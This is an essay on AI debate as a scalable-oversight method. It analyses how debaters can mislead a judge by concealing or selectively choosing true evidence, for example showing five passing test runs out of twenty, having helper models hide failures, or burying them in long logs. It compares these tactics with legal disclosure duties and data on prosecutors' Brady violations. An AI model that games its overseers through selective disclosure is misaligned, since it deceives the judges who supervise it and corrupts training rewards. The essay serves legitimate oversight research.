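# Duties to Disclose Adverse Evidence in AI Debate

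## How can an AI debater win by leaving something out?

AI debate is a way to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks the winner, and that debater earns the reward. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

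A debater can win by telling the judge only true things and leaving out the evidence that hurts its case. Lawyers face the same temptation, so the law imposes duties to disclose. Each side must give the other relevant material before trial (discovery), prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, and lawyers must cite binding law that goes against their client. Similar rules might work for AI debaters, though a judge who cannot see what a debater withheld will have trouble enforcing them.

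### The procedure and the hope behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Training repeats the game many times, typically with the same model on both sides, and each verdict reinforces whatever behaviour won. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a graded reward. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one.

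The original hope for debate rested on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears these points even if they had not thought of them, because each debater benefits from exposing a weakness in the other's answer. If liars reliably lose such exchanges, training should push both debaters towards honesty.

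There is also a mathematical argument for debate. A judge with limited computing time can solve problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed solution. By watching a perfectly played debate, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Debate helps because it follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and strong opponents steer it to the point that matters. But in this theorem everything relevant follows from the question itself, which the judge and both debaters have, so neither debater has private evidence to withhold.

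Researchers are still studying how well debate works in practice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges and mixed results for AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of training rewards when the answer comes from a model stronger than the judge.

### Why an omission gives the opponent nothing to refute

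Current theory still depends on attacking what the other side said. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debaters who zoom in on flaws in particular parts of the opponent's argument until the dispute is simple enough for a human to settle. This works against a false statement but not against an omission, because an omission adds no false statement to the transcript, and zooming in on the true ones only confirms that they are true.

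Winning by leaving something out is a standard situation in the economics of disclosure. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) models a sender who must speak "nothing but the truth" but need not speak the "whole truth". Something close to this happened in debates between humans at OpenAI in late 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that the dishonest side often broke a physics problem down in the wrong way, then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note that honest debaters still choose which correct claims to present, although they are concerned with side effects when the verdict is right.

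Adverse information is anything a debater has that would lower the judge's confidence in that debater's side. An omission is a failure to give the judge adverse information. A debater can omit it through concealment, which means saying nothing where the debater could have shown evidence, or through selection, which means filling the available space with the most favourable true evidence from a larger pool.

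In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to leave evidence out. A sender holds *N* pieces of evidence and may show up to *K* of them. When *K* equals *N*, the sender can hide evidence only by leaving a slot empty. When *N* is much larger than *K*, the sender can fill every slot and still leave out unfavorable evidence through selection. In their experiment with human participants, selection was often the larger source of distortion, mainly because it was far more common. They also judge selection harder to detect, which makes sense because an empty slot at least gives the receiver a reason to ask what is missing.

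A debater that never looked for adverse evidence has not omitted any in this sense. If it ran five tests, saw five passes and stopped, it has no adverse evidence to disclose, however careless it was. If it kept running tests until it had five passes and left out the failures, it reported its results selectively. A debater might also avoid running a test because it expects a bad result. That may be worse than carelessness, but a duty to disclose the evidence it holds would not cover this, so a separate duty to investigate would be needed.

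### Twenty test runs, five of them shown

Suppose a debater argues that a software update is safe. The debater has the results of 20 test runs, 16 passes and 4 failures, and the rules let it show the judge 5 of them.

If someone drew the five at random, there would be 15,504 possible draws, of which 4,368 contain only passes:

$$\frac{\binom{16}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{4368}{15504} \approx 0.28$$

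So a random draw would look spotless about 28% of the time. If the debater chooses the five, they are all passes every time.

Suppose a judge starts out thinking it equally likely that none of the 20 runs failed or that four did. The judge sees five passes and mistakes them for a random draw. A random draw of five runs would be certain to contain only passes if none of the 20 failed, and 28% likely to if four did, so the judge's confidence in a clean record rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.28), or about 78%. It should have stayed at 50%, because a debater free to choose which runs to show would have shown five passes in either case.

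The error gets worse as the update does.

| Failures among the 20 runs | Chance that 5 random runs all pass | Chance that 5 chosen runs all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 100% |

A debater who chooses which five of 20 runs to show can show five passes even if the other 15 failed, so the five passes establish only that at least five runs passed. If 16 runs failed, only four passes remain, and the debater must either show a failure or leave a slot empty, which is concealment.

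A judge can also be too suspicious. An honest debater that drew its five runs at random would still show a clean set 28% of the time. An honest debater that ran only five tests on an update with a one-in-five failure rate would show one about 33% of the time. A judge who treated every clean set as evidence of cheating would therefore sometimes wrongly find that an honest debater had withheld evidence. The judge cannot settle the matter by counting tests, either. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) realistically assumes that the receiver does not observe how many further experiments the sender ran or how the undisclosed ones came out.

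In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) give an example with two advocates and a receiver who averages the observations shown, without correcting for selection. One observation in five has the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If the record contains equal numbers of each, the receiver arrives at 6.5, even though every observation is genuine and both advocates presented evidence.

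### When the opponent can supply what is missing, and when it cannot

If the opponent has the same 20 runs, it will probably show the four failures, and there is evidence that this kind of correction can work well.

Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture and claimed different digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, three revealed by each debater. The debaters could not fake pixels, but they could choose ones that supported their claims. Because the classifier had trained on randomly picked pixels, it treated the chosen pixels as if they were random, the same mistake the judge of the software update made. Even so, its accuracy was 88.9% in debate, compared with 59.4% on random pixels, provided the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Evidence selected by two opponents who both see everything can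 evidently be more useful to a judge than a random sample.

The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink in them. Under this rule, an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people in every role. Two debaters read a short story that the judge could not see, argued for different answers to a question about it, and quoted short passages as evidence. The judge saw about 3.5% of the story on average. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% when they questioned a single expert whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single expert, the judge had failed to get key evidence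 from a dishonest expert. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when they needed to, even though they had the whole story. These shares are rough because each condition produced only about 25 wrong verdicts.

Outside such experiments, the opponent often lacks that access, and the information may be private. If a debater ran 20 tests in its own workspace, its opponent has never seen the log. Michael and colleagues suggest that putting the same model on both sides could remove differences in access to information. This helps with whatever the model learned in training, but two copies do not share the results of tests that only one of them ran. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit, noting that debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if the coin stays hidden.

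The difficulty of testing can have the same effect as secrecy. The opponent might be free to run its own tests, but if each takes hours, or if the failures appear only under an unusual configuration, it may run out of time or budget before it finds one. It can still tell the judge that failures might exist, but the debater with five passes will reply that only it has produced evidence.

If none of the 20 runs triggered a serious bug, neither debater knows about it, so nobody has omitted it and a duty to disclose would not reveal it. The judge may then mistake the opponent's silence for agreement. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, an argument stood if the other side could not show a flaw in it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find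 with any feasible amount of computation.

Debaters may also leave out information that neither gains by raising. This can happen when both answers could be wrong. Suppose two debaters defend rival updates that both corrupt backups. Each may know about the flaw but gain nothing by mentioning it, because the flaw does not make its own update look better than the other. This cannot happen when the two answers are simply "safe" and "unsafe", since whatever hurts one helps the other.

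### From the law of evidence to a duty to disclose

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour, but only when the other debater has shown it to be misleading. This partial remedy fails whenever the opponent lacks the missing evidence. They also consider questions about random processes, where a debater can present an outcome whose every step is plausible but which is extremely improbable as a whole. The opponent could answer with a different plausible outcome, but a dishonest opponent could use the same reply against a fair sample.

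Courts have much longer experience with advocates who are paid to win. Bowman compares debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. The comparison fits the 2018 design less well, because its debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Bowman assigns the sides, as do Michael and colleagues, and a trial in effect does the same. A debater with a bad case it cannot drop has the most to gain from leaving evidence out. Michael and colleagues also list a complaint about litigation called "trial by ambush", in which advocates keep evidence secret before trial to catch the other side unprepared.

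In *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed learning from the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Those rules admit relevant evidence by default, and evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable. Most of the rules are exceptions to this default. Rule 403, for example, lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the risk of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. O'Keefe suggests training debaters not to make the kinds of arguments that have misled juries, or having a mediator remove them before the judge sees them. A newsletter commenter called the idea sensible but cautioned that rules built for deciding guilt may not carry over to debate.

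These rules govern what to keep from the judge. The debater with 20 test runs would satisfy all of them, since its five passing runs are relevant, genuine and not inflammatory. The judge still lacks the other fifteen runs, and a rule that brings them in has to be a disclosure duty, meaning an obligation to give adverse information to the opponent, the judge or both.

It is unclear whether a duty to disclose adverse evidence would help judges reach more correct verdicts, or whether anyone could check that a debater had obeyed it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows why checking is hard even when the data is authentic. The receiver cannot verify whether the sender left data out or how much the sender had to begin with. A debater that ran 20 tests can hand over five passing results and claim it ran only five tests, and a judge cannot tell it from an honest debater that ran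 five.

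## What do the legal duties to disclose require, and what would each ask of an AI debater?

Discovery, the prosecutor's duty to disclose exculpatory evidence and the lawyer's duty to cite adverse authority would each miss something if a designer copied them word for word into AI debate. None of them was designed for a debater with 20 test runs, 4 failures and room to show 5 results.

### Civil discovery

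Rule 26(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, requires each party to name certain witnesses and hand over or describe certain documents without waiting for a request (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*). But this duty covers only material the party "may use to support its claims or defenses", so a company can leave out a damaging memo it does not intend to use. The earlier *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1991) proposed a broader duty to name anyone likely to have information that "bears significantly on any claim or defense", whichever side the information helped.

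The other side has to ask for the damaging memo to get it. Rule 26(b)(1) lets it obtain anything relevant to either side's case, unless the material is privileged or the request is out of proportion to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on the stakes, the parties' resources, their relative access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Under Rule 34, a request for documents or data must describe the items wanted "with reasonable particularity". A party that objects must state whether it is holding anything back because of the objection.

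Under Rule 26(e), a party that learns an earlier disclosure or response was materially incomplete or wrong must correct it. Under one court opinion on FindLaw, "learns" includes gaps the party "should have been aware of". Rule 26(g) requires a signature on every disclosure and response. By signing an automatic disclosure, a lawyer certifies that it is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry". The certificate on a response to a request covers compliance with the rules, proper purpose and reasonableness, but does not mention completeness. The explicit promise of completeness therefore applies mainly to evidence that helps the party disclosing it.

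The standard penalty has the same bias. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that fails to disclose information cannot use it at trial, unless the failure was harmless or substantially justified. This can be severe. The National Law Review's *A Costly Discovery Misstep* (2026) describes a software company, Deque Systems, that lost all its claims after a court excluded its late damages evidence. But a party that hides a document that hurts its case never wanted to use it, so exclusion does not punish that party. In such cases the judge has other options, including telling the jury about the failure, treating disputed facts as established, or entering judgment against the offender. If a party destroys electronic records, the court may presume they were unfavourable, but only if it finds the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

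Rule 26(b)(3) also protects working papers, meaning documents prepared "in anticipation of litigation or for trial". An opponent can get them only by showing that it has a substantial need for them and cannot obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's opinions and legal theories. This exception would be far too broad in AI debate, because nearly everything a debater produces is preparation for the debate. The log of 20 test runs would arguably be protected. A designer who wanted to let debaters plan privately could protect their strategy notes, but would have to exclude test results.

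The rules on expert witnesses come closer to what a designer would want. An expert hired to testify must list "the facts or data considered", including any the expert did not rely on, so an expert who looked at all 20 runs would have to list all 20. But Rule 26(b)(4)(D) ordinarily shields what an expert knows if a party hired that expert only to help it prepare. On the text of these rules, a litigant could have one expert run 20 tests and show the testifying expert only the five passes. A debater could likewise have a helper model run the tests and pass along only the favorable results.

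Written as an instruction to the debater, discovery would be something like this: "Before the debate, give your opponent every result you may show. If your opponent asks for your other results, search for all of them, hand them over, and correct your answer if more turn up." A debater that followed only the first sentence would not disclose its four failures. Under the second sentence, it would have to disclose them if its opponent asked, but the opponent may not know to ask.

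*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which a party cannot justify a request for evidence without the evidence it is requesting. The paper surveys 24 proceedings in which parties contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. One court that did order it, in *State v. Pickett*, had heard about a flaw that an audit found in a similar program. That audit was possible only because another court had ordered disclosure earlier. The designer of an AI debate can easily avoid this problem by treating every debater as having asked for everything.

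Even perfect discovery gives the evidence only to the opponent. The judge still sees only the five passes until the opponent reads the log, recognises the failures and uses some of its limited space to point them out.

### The prosecutor's duty

Prosecutors' constitutional duty to disclose favourable evidence comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said that his companion, Boblit, had done the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements, and the prosecution showed him several but withheld the one in which Boblit admitted the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the accused after a request violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecution acted in good faith.

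Later cases dropped the requirement that the defence request the evidence and settled what "material" means. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bagley* (1985), evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have changed the result, meaning a probability "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". The test covers evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility as well as evidence that points directly to innocence. The Court also explained that a partial answer can do more harm than silence, because if the defence asks for something specific and the prosecution's answer leaves it out, the defence will reasonably infer that it does not exist and may abandon a promising line of investigation.

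The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) made the materiality test more precise. Louisiana had sentenced Curtis Kyles to death for murder after the prosecution told his lawyers that it had "no exculpatory evidence of any nature". In fact the state had conflicting descriptions from eyewitnesses, a list of cars parked at the scene that did not include Kyles's, and several inconsistent statements from an informant who had himself been driving the victim's car. The Court ordered a new trial and clarified four points:

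- The defendant does not have to show that disclosure would probably have led to an acquittal.
- He does not have to show that the remaining evidence was too weak to convict him.
- Once a court finds that the withheld evidence was material, it cannot go on to excuse the failure as harmless.
- The court must consider the combined effect of everything withheld, not each item separately.

The last point matters for the software update. Suppose the judge will call the update safe if at most 10% of the 20 runs failed. One failure is 5%, so a debater that considered each failure separately could conclude that none of the four would change the verdict. But the four together make a failure rate of 20%, so the debater would lose if the judge saw them all.

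*Kyles* also requires the prosecution to make the first judgment about what to disclose, because the defence cannot weigh evidence it has never seen and the prosecution "alone can know what is undisclosed". The Supreme Court rejected Louisiana's suggestion that prosecutors should not be responsible for evidence known only to the police. Prosecutors have a duty to learn of favourable evidence known to others working on the government's side of the case, including the police. Otherwise the police could decide what the defence received by choosing what to pass on. The Court thought this burden was manageable because prosecutors can set up procedures for collecting the information.

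The state also asked for more leeway, since it is hard to know before a trial what will matter. The Court replied that any disclosure rule would require judgment, because even a duty to hand over every favourable item would leave the prosecutor to decide what was favourable, which often depends on the other evidence. The Court expected a careful prosecutor to disclose in doubtful cases.

In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court had already attributed one prosecutor's knowledge to the whole office. The government's case depended almost entirely on a witness named Taliento, and its lawyer told the jury that nobody had promised Taliento he would escape indictment. One prosecutor later swore that he had made such a promise. The prosecutor who tried the case swore that this colleague had assured him there was none. The Court ordered a new trial without deciding which of them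 was right, because a promise by one government attorney counts as the government's, and it does not matter whether the failure to disclose it was negligent or deliberate.

For a debater, the counterparts of the police are helper models, other copies of itself and the tools that run its tests. Suppose a helper ran the 20 tests and reported only five passing results to the debater. A duty that covered only what the debater itself had seen would give the debater a reason to arrange this. Under the rule in *Kyles*, the debater would have to ask the helper for the rest and would be responsible for all 20 results. This rule avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what an AI system knows, because a designer can define the team by who worked for whom. The duty to inquire covers only what the team has already found, so no one would have to run a 21st test.

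A common shortcut is the open-file policy, under which a prosecutor lets the defence read the whole file. The Constitution does not require this, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickler v. Greene* (1999) shows its weakness. The defence did not ask for exculpatory evidence because it had access to the prosecutor's file, but the police had other files with notes and letters that cast serious doubt on an important eyewitness. The Court identified three elements of a violation: the evidence must favour the accused, the state must have suppressed it, and prejudice must have resulted. The first two were clearly met, but the claim failed on prejudice because the Court thought the other evidence would probably have led to the same conviction and sentence. A rule requiring an AI debater to share its whole folder would have the same weakness if the failed runs were in a different folder, and it might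 lead the opponent to stop looking.

*Strickler* also shows how much the materiality test can excuse. Garrett and Gershowitz (2026), in *The Brady Materiality Standard*, review objections to the test, including that prosecutors have to apply it before trial even though it depends on what happens at trial. In a dissent in *Bagley*, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that the test invites a prosecutor "to gamble, to play the odds". Training an AI debater to win would encourage the same gamble. Garrett and Gershowitz also criticise judges who ask how guilty the defendant looks instead of how the missing evidence would have affected the jury. Someone checking an AI debate could make the same mistake by asking whether the update still seems safe.

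In AI debate, a designer can approximately measure materiality, which a court has to guess. Once withheld runs come to light, the designer can add them to the transcript, run an AI judge on it many times and see how often the verdict changes. The result is approximate because the opponent might have argued quite differently if it had seen the runs. The Court in *Bagley* acknowledged how hard it is to reconstruct the trial that would have taken place.

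The 1984 version of the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.8(d), quoted in *Kyles*, requires prosecutors to make timely disclosure of all evidence or information "known to the prosecutor that tends to negate the guilt of the accused" or that mitigates the offence. This ethical duty applies without any prediction about whether the evidence might change the result. But "known to the prosecutor" is narrower on its face than the duty in *Kyles* to find out what the police know.

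The constitutional rule would instruct a debater: "Find out what everyone working for you has learned. If the results you have not shown could together undermine confidence in a verdict for you, give them to your opponent before the debate." In the example, the debater would have to disclose all four failures. If there had been only two, a failure rate of exactly 10%, it could argue that the verdict would have been the same and withhold both. A version of Rule 3.8(d) would require it to disclose them.

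Both versions assume that one side is a prosecutor, which does not fit debate very well. The prosecutor represents a government whose interest, the Court has often said, is "not that it shall win a case, but that justice shall be done". The prosecutor also has the police on its side, which helps explain why it bears the burden. *Bagley* calls the duty a "limited departure from a pure adversary model". AI debaters are usually copies of the same model with the same budget, and both earn their reward by winning, so neither is naturally the prosecutor. But if only one debater has the test log, it is in the prosecutor's position with respect to that log. The duty could therefore fall on whichever side has private records, which in many debates would be both.

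### Adverse authority

The third duty runs to the court itself. Under Model Rule 3.3(a)(2), a lawyer must not knowingly fail to disclose adverse authority to the tribunal. The text in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* contains several limits:

- The duty covers "legal authority", such as a statute or a court decision. It does not cover facts, so a damaging memo falls outside it.
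- The authority must come from the controlling jurisdiction. A lawyer arguing a question of Kansas law does not have to volunteer a contrary decision from Ohio.
- It must be "directly adverse" to the client's position, which leaves room for argument about cases that are merely unhelpful.
- The lawyer must actually know of it. Failing to do the research may be bad lawyering, but it does not breach this rule.
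- The duty applies only if opposing counsel has not already disclosed the authority.

Because of the last limit, the rule makes up for a weak opponent's omissions. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* points out that a lawyer must cite the case even when the other side has missed it. The lawyer can still argue that the case differs from the client's. In North Dakota Courts' version, the duty ends when the lawyer withdraws or the tribunal decides the issue.

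This duty has an advantage over the other two because it covers public material. A judge who suspects that a lawyer has left out an important case can look it up, and so can a clerk or an appeal court. Read literally, the rule would require nothing of the debater with 20 runs, because a private test log is not legal authority, and nobody else could look it up. The rule would fit better where the adverse material is a published benchmark result or a well-known paper, which a judge with a search tool could find.

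A designer could extend the rule to facts by requiring a debater to tell the judge about every failed run it knows of that its opponent has not mentioned. This would be a strong duty because it applies without a request, doesn't require the debater to estimate what would change the verdict, and informs the judge even if the opponent is inattentive. It would still miss failures that only a helper had seen. A debater might also argue that a crash under an unusual configuration is not "directly adverse" to the claim that the update is safe. The disclosure would also need its own space in the transcript, because if the four failures counted towards the limit of five results, an honest debater would have room for only one of its 16 passes.

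The rest of Rule 3.3 forbids false statements and evidence the lawyer knows to be false, which also covers some omissions. Under a comment to the D.C. Bar's version, failing to disclose something can sometimes amount to an affirmative misrepresentation. A debater that shows only five passing runs and calls them "the test results" has arguably made a false statement. It could avoid this by calling them "five runs that passed", though the judge may be no better informed.

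### What a designer could borrow from each

| | Civil discovery | Prosecutor's constitutional duty | Prosecutor's ethics rule, 3.8(d) | Adverse authority, Rule 3.3(a)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Every party | The prosecution | The individual prosecutor | Every lawyer before the court |
| To whom | The other parties | The defence | The defence | The court |
| Request needed | Only for material the party does not plan to use | No | No | No |
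| Knowledge that counts | What a reasonable inquiry would find | What the whole team knows, including the police | What the prosecutor knows | What the lawyer actually knows |
| How important | Relevant and proportionate | Reasonable probability of a different result, taken together | Tends to negate guilt or mitigate the offence | Directly adverse and controlling |
| Who enforces it | The trial judge, usually when the opponent complains | Courts reviewing the conviction | Professional disciplinary bodies | The court and disciplinary bodies |

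The most useful duty for a debater would combine the broad view of knowledge from *Kyles*, the low threshold from Rule 3.8(d), and direct disclosure to the judge from Rule 3.3. For the software update, the debater would have to collect every result its helpers had obtained, give the opponent the full log, and tell the judge about the four failures.

In *Bagley*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for prosecutors. It reasoned that treating every failure to disclose favourable evidence as an error, however trivial the evidence, would place an impossible burden on prosecutors and leave too many convictions open to challenge. The burden is a weaker objection in AI debate, where copying a log takes almost no effort. But a real log might run to thousands of entries and take much longer to read, which is a good reason to send all of it to the opponent and only the adverse results to the judge.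 The worry about reopening verdicts remains, especially if training has already used thousands of them as rewards by the time someone discovers an omission.

North Dakota's rule also requires more of a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding, where the other side is absent. The lawyer must tell the court all known facts that would help it reach an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". In an AI debate the opponent is present, but if it has never seen the test log, it can do little more about the four failures than an absent party could. By that reasoning, a debater should have to tell the judge the whole truth about any evidence that only its own side can see, but could argue as a partisan about everything else.

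## How well do lawyers obey these duties?

When only one debater can see a piece of evidence, a duty to tell the judge about it relies on that debater to come forward. The prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence relies on the prosecutor in the same way. Researchers have measured prosecutors' compliance mainly by reading rulings on *Brady* claims, in which a convicted defendant argues that the prosecution withheld evidence favourable to the defence.

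### What the rulings show

*The Brady Database* (Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher, 2024) collected state and federal rulings from 2015 to 2019. Of the 1,340 cases found in the initial search, 808 were about withheld evidence. Courts found a violation in 81 of these (10%). Defendants who won had waited ten years on average. Prosecutors, rather than police, were responsible for most of the violations and were almost never referred to the Bar for discipline.

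Many of the other 90% of claims were weak, but in 110 cases the court agreed that the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence and upheld the conviction anyway because the evidence was not material. Garrett and Gershowitz set aside seven of these, in which the defence got the evidence late but could still use it, and studied the remaining 103. Adding the 81 violations gives 184 rulings in which a court found that the defence had not received favourable evidence as it should have. In 56% of these, the conviction stood because the evidence was not material. In an earlier study by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), the defence lost 90% of such decisions, but that study used a different sample and counted late disclosure as withholding.

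In 79 of the 103 cases (77%), the withheld material was purely impeachment evidence, meaning evidence that a witness should not be believed, such as a secret plea deal or an earlier contradictory statement. The same was true of 39 of the 81 violations (48%). Courts seem especially unlikely to find a violation when the withheld evidence is a witness's criminal record. No violation rested on an undisclosed prior conviction, but 16 of the immaterial cases involved one.

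Garrett and Gershowitz nevertheless thought most of the 103 rulings reasonable. In one, for example, the prosecution had hidden a witness's pending charges, but the jury already knew about his 20 previous convictions. Nearly all the courts stated the legal test correctly, but in seven cases (7%, although the article's introduction gives "nearly 10%") the court considered only how guilty the defendant looked. One of these was *Hill v. Wetzel*, a double murder case. The police files held neighbours' statements that contradicted the prosecution's timeline, and documents that supported the defendant's first account, in which someone else had committed one of the killings. In assessing materiality, the court discussed none of this evidence and relied on her later confession. The 103 cases are not a random sample, so they cannot establish how often judges in general reason this way.

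### Mistakes and misconduct

McAward (2025), in *Understanding Brady Violations*, studied only successful claims. There were 386 between 2004 and 2022, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Two New Law Review Articles Highlight Cause and Effect of Brady Violations*. A prosecutor acting alone had withheld the evidence in 49% of the cases, and law enforcement was responsible in 31%. Prosecutors who broke the rule acted in bad faith about two-thirds of the time. But in 51% of all the cases, the evidence never reached the prosecutor handling the trial.

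*Mapping the Path of Brady Violations* (Gould, Senn and colleagues, 2021) examined fewer cases in more detail. It covered 22 convictions of innocent people in which a court had found that the state withheld important evidence. For each case, the researchers built a decision tree, a chart of the events from crime to exoneration that marks where the case could have gone differently. The cases contained 73 pieces of disputed evidence, and courts had ruled 52 of them to be violations. The researchers judged 37% of these 52 intentional and 31% reckless or negligent, and could not classify the rest. Slightly over half of the violations they could classify were therefore judged intentional, although the 37% figure looks milder than McAward's result.

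"Intentional" here includes cases where a prosecutor looks at a document, sincerely decides that it does not matter and leaves it out. Gould and colleagues found that misjudgements of importance contributed to 29% of the confirmed violations. In one case, police did not disclose that another suspect had been beating his girlfriend, because they thought this unremarkable for a drug dealer. An appeal court disagreed, because the suspect had also had a sexual relationship with the victim. Lack of time played a part in 18% of the violations and mislaid evidence in 16%. By far the most common factor, at 81%, was that officials seemed set on convicting this particular defendant. McAward says in Forensic Magazine's *Study is Largest-ever Examination of Brady Violations* that even prosecutors who want to follow the rules find it hard to see the importance of evidence against their own theory.

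Some prosecutors disclosed evidence in ways that made it nearly useless. One team included a victim's contradictory statements in a huge volume of documents that it handed over at the last possible moment. Another put the names of helpful witnesses on a long list without indicating what they knew. An AI debater could do the same by disclosing its four failed test runs in a log of ten thousand entries.

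### The violations nobody found

None of these figures measures how often prosecutors withhold evidence. A violation enters the data only if someone finds the evidence, a lawyer brings a claim and a court rules on it, and finding the evidence often depends on luck. In one case that Gould and colleagues studied, witnesses who had pointed police to one suspect read in the newspaper that someone else had been convicted, and called the defence. John Thompson had spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana and was within four weeks of execution when a private investigator found, by chance, blood evidence that prosecutors had hidden.

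If half of all violations come to light, the 81 in the database imply a total of 162, and if one in a hundred does, they imply 8,100. The rulings are consistent with either total. Known violations would be a tiny fraction of all prosecutions whether prosecutors seldom withhold evidence or seldom get caught, so that fraction, which defenders of prosecutors cite, doesn't show that violations are rare. McAward finds no quantitative evidence of the "epidemic" that one federal judge described. That is a fair conclusion, but data of this kind could hardly reveal an epidemic if there were one.

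The missing cases probably differ from the known ones, too. Careful concealment is harder to discover than a clerical error, so the data should understate how often it happens. Homicides make up 49% of McAward's sample, perhaps partly because a person serving a short sentence has little reason to spend ten years on a claim.

Another approach is to study the cases of people who were later exonerated. The National Registry of Exonerations, as Garrett and Gershowitz report, found that concealment of favourable evidence contributed to the convictions of 44% of exonerees. This figure may be inflated because uncovering such evidence is one way to get exonerated, but it also misses concealment that remains undiscovered after an exoneration. DNA cases avoid the first problem, since a DNA test can clear someone without anyone opening the prosecutor's files. Among the first 200 people exonerated by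 DNA in the United States, 133 had written rulings in their cases. Only 21 of those 133 had claimed that the state withheld evidence, and courts had granted three of those claims.

### Why a prosecutor might take the gamble

Daughety and Reinganum (2018), in *Evidence Suppression by Prosecutors*, model the decision mathematically. A prosecutor who comes across proof of innocence can disclose it, which ends the case, or suppress it and win. In simplified notation, a conviction is worth *S* to the prosecutor's career, and knowingly convicting an innocent person has a moral cost *t*, which varies from one prosecutor to another. With probability *q* the defendant later finds the evidence, the court voids the conviction and the prosecutor loses *S*. A judge then investigates with probability *r*, and the investigation proves the suppression with probability *w*, which brings a penalty *k*. Disclosing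 is worth zero, so a prosecutor suppresses the evidence when

$$(1-q)S - qrwk > t$$

In an invented example, *S* is 10, the chance of discovery is 10%, *r* and *w* are both 50%, and the penalty is 20. The left side is then 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so every prosecutor with a moral cost below 8.5 suppresses the evidence. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to 8. Doubling the chance of discovery lowers it to 7, because the prosecutor also loses the conviction if the evidence is discovered.

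The judge also has to decide whether to investigate. Exposing a violation is rewarding, but investigating is burdensome, and the judge does not know whether the prosecutor hid the evidence or never saw it. If most prosecutors are honest, an investigation will probably turn up nothing, so fewer judges will investigate. In equilibrium, some prosecutors suppress evidence and some judges investigate. Acting on a violation can also harm the judge personally. After Judge Thomas Goethals disqualified the Orange County District Attorney's office from a murder case over its chronic failure to disclose evidence, the office used its right to challenge judges to keep him off other important cases.

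Daughety and Reinganum then add a second prosecutor. If both see the evidence, either can disclose it, so suppression requires both to stay silent. Prosecutors may be more willing to suppress evidence when both have seen it than when only one has, but suppression still happens less often. Suppose 60% of prosecutors would suppress evidence that only they had seen, and 70% would suppress it if both had seen it. If the two decide independently, both stay silent only 49% of the time. But when the team decides who will see such evidence, and the judge cannot observe that decision, the team lets only one member see it. An AI debater does much the same thing if it has a helper run its tests and never asks for the failures.

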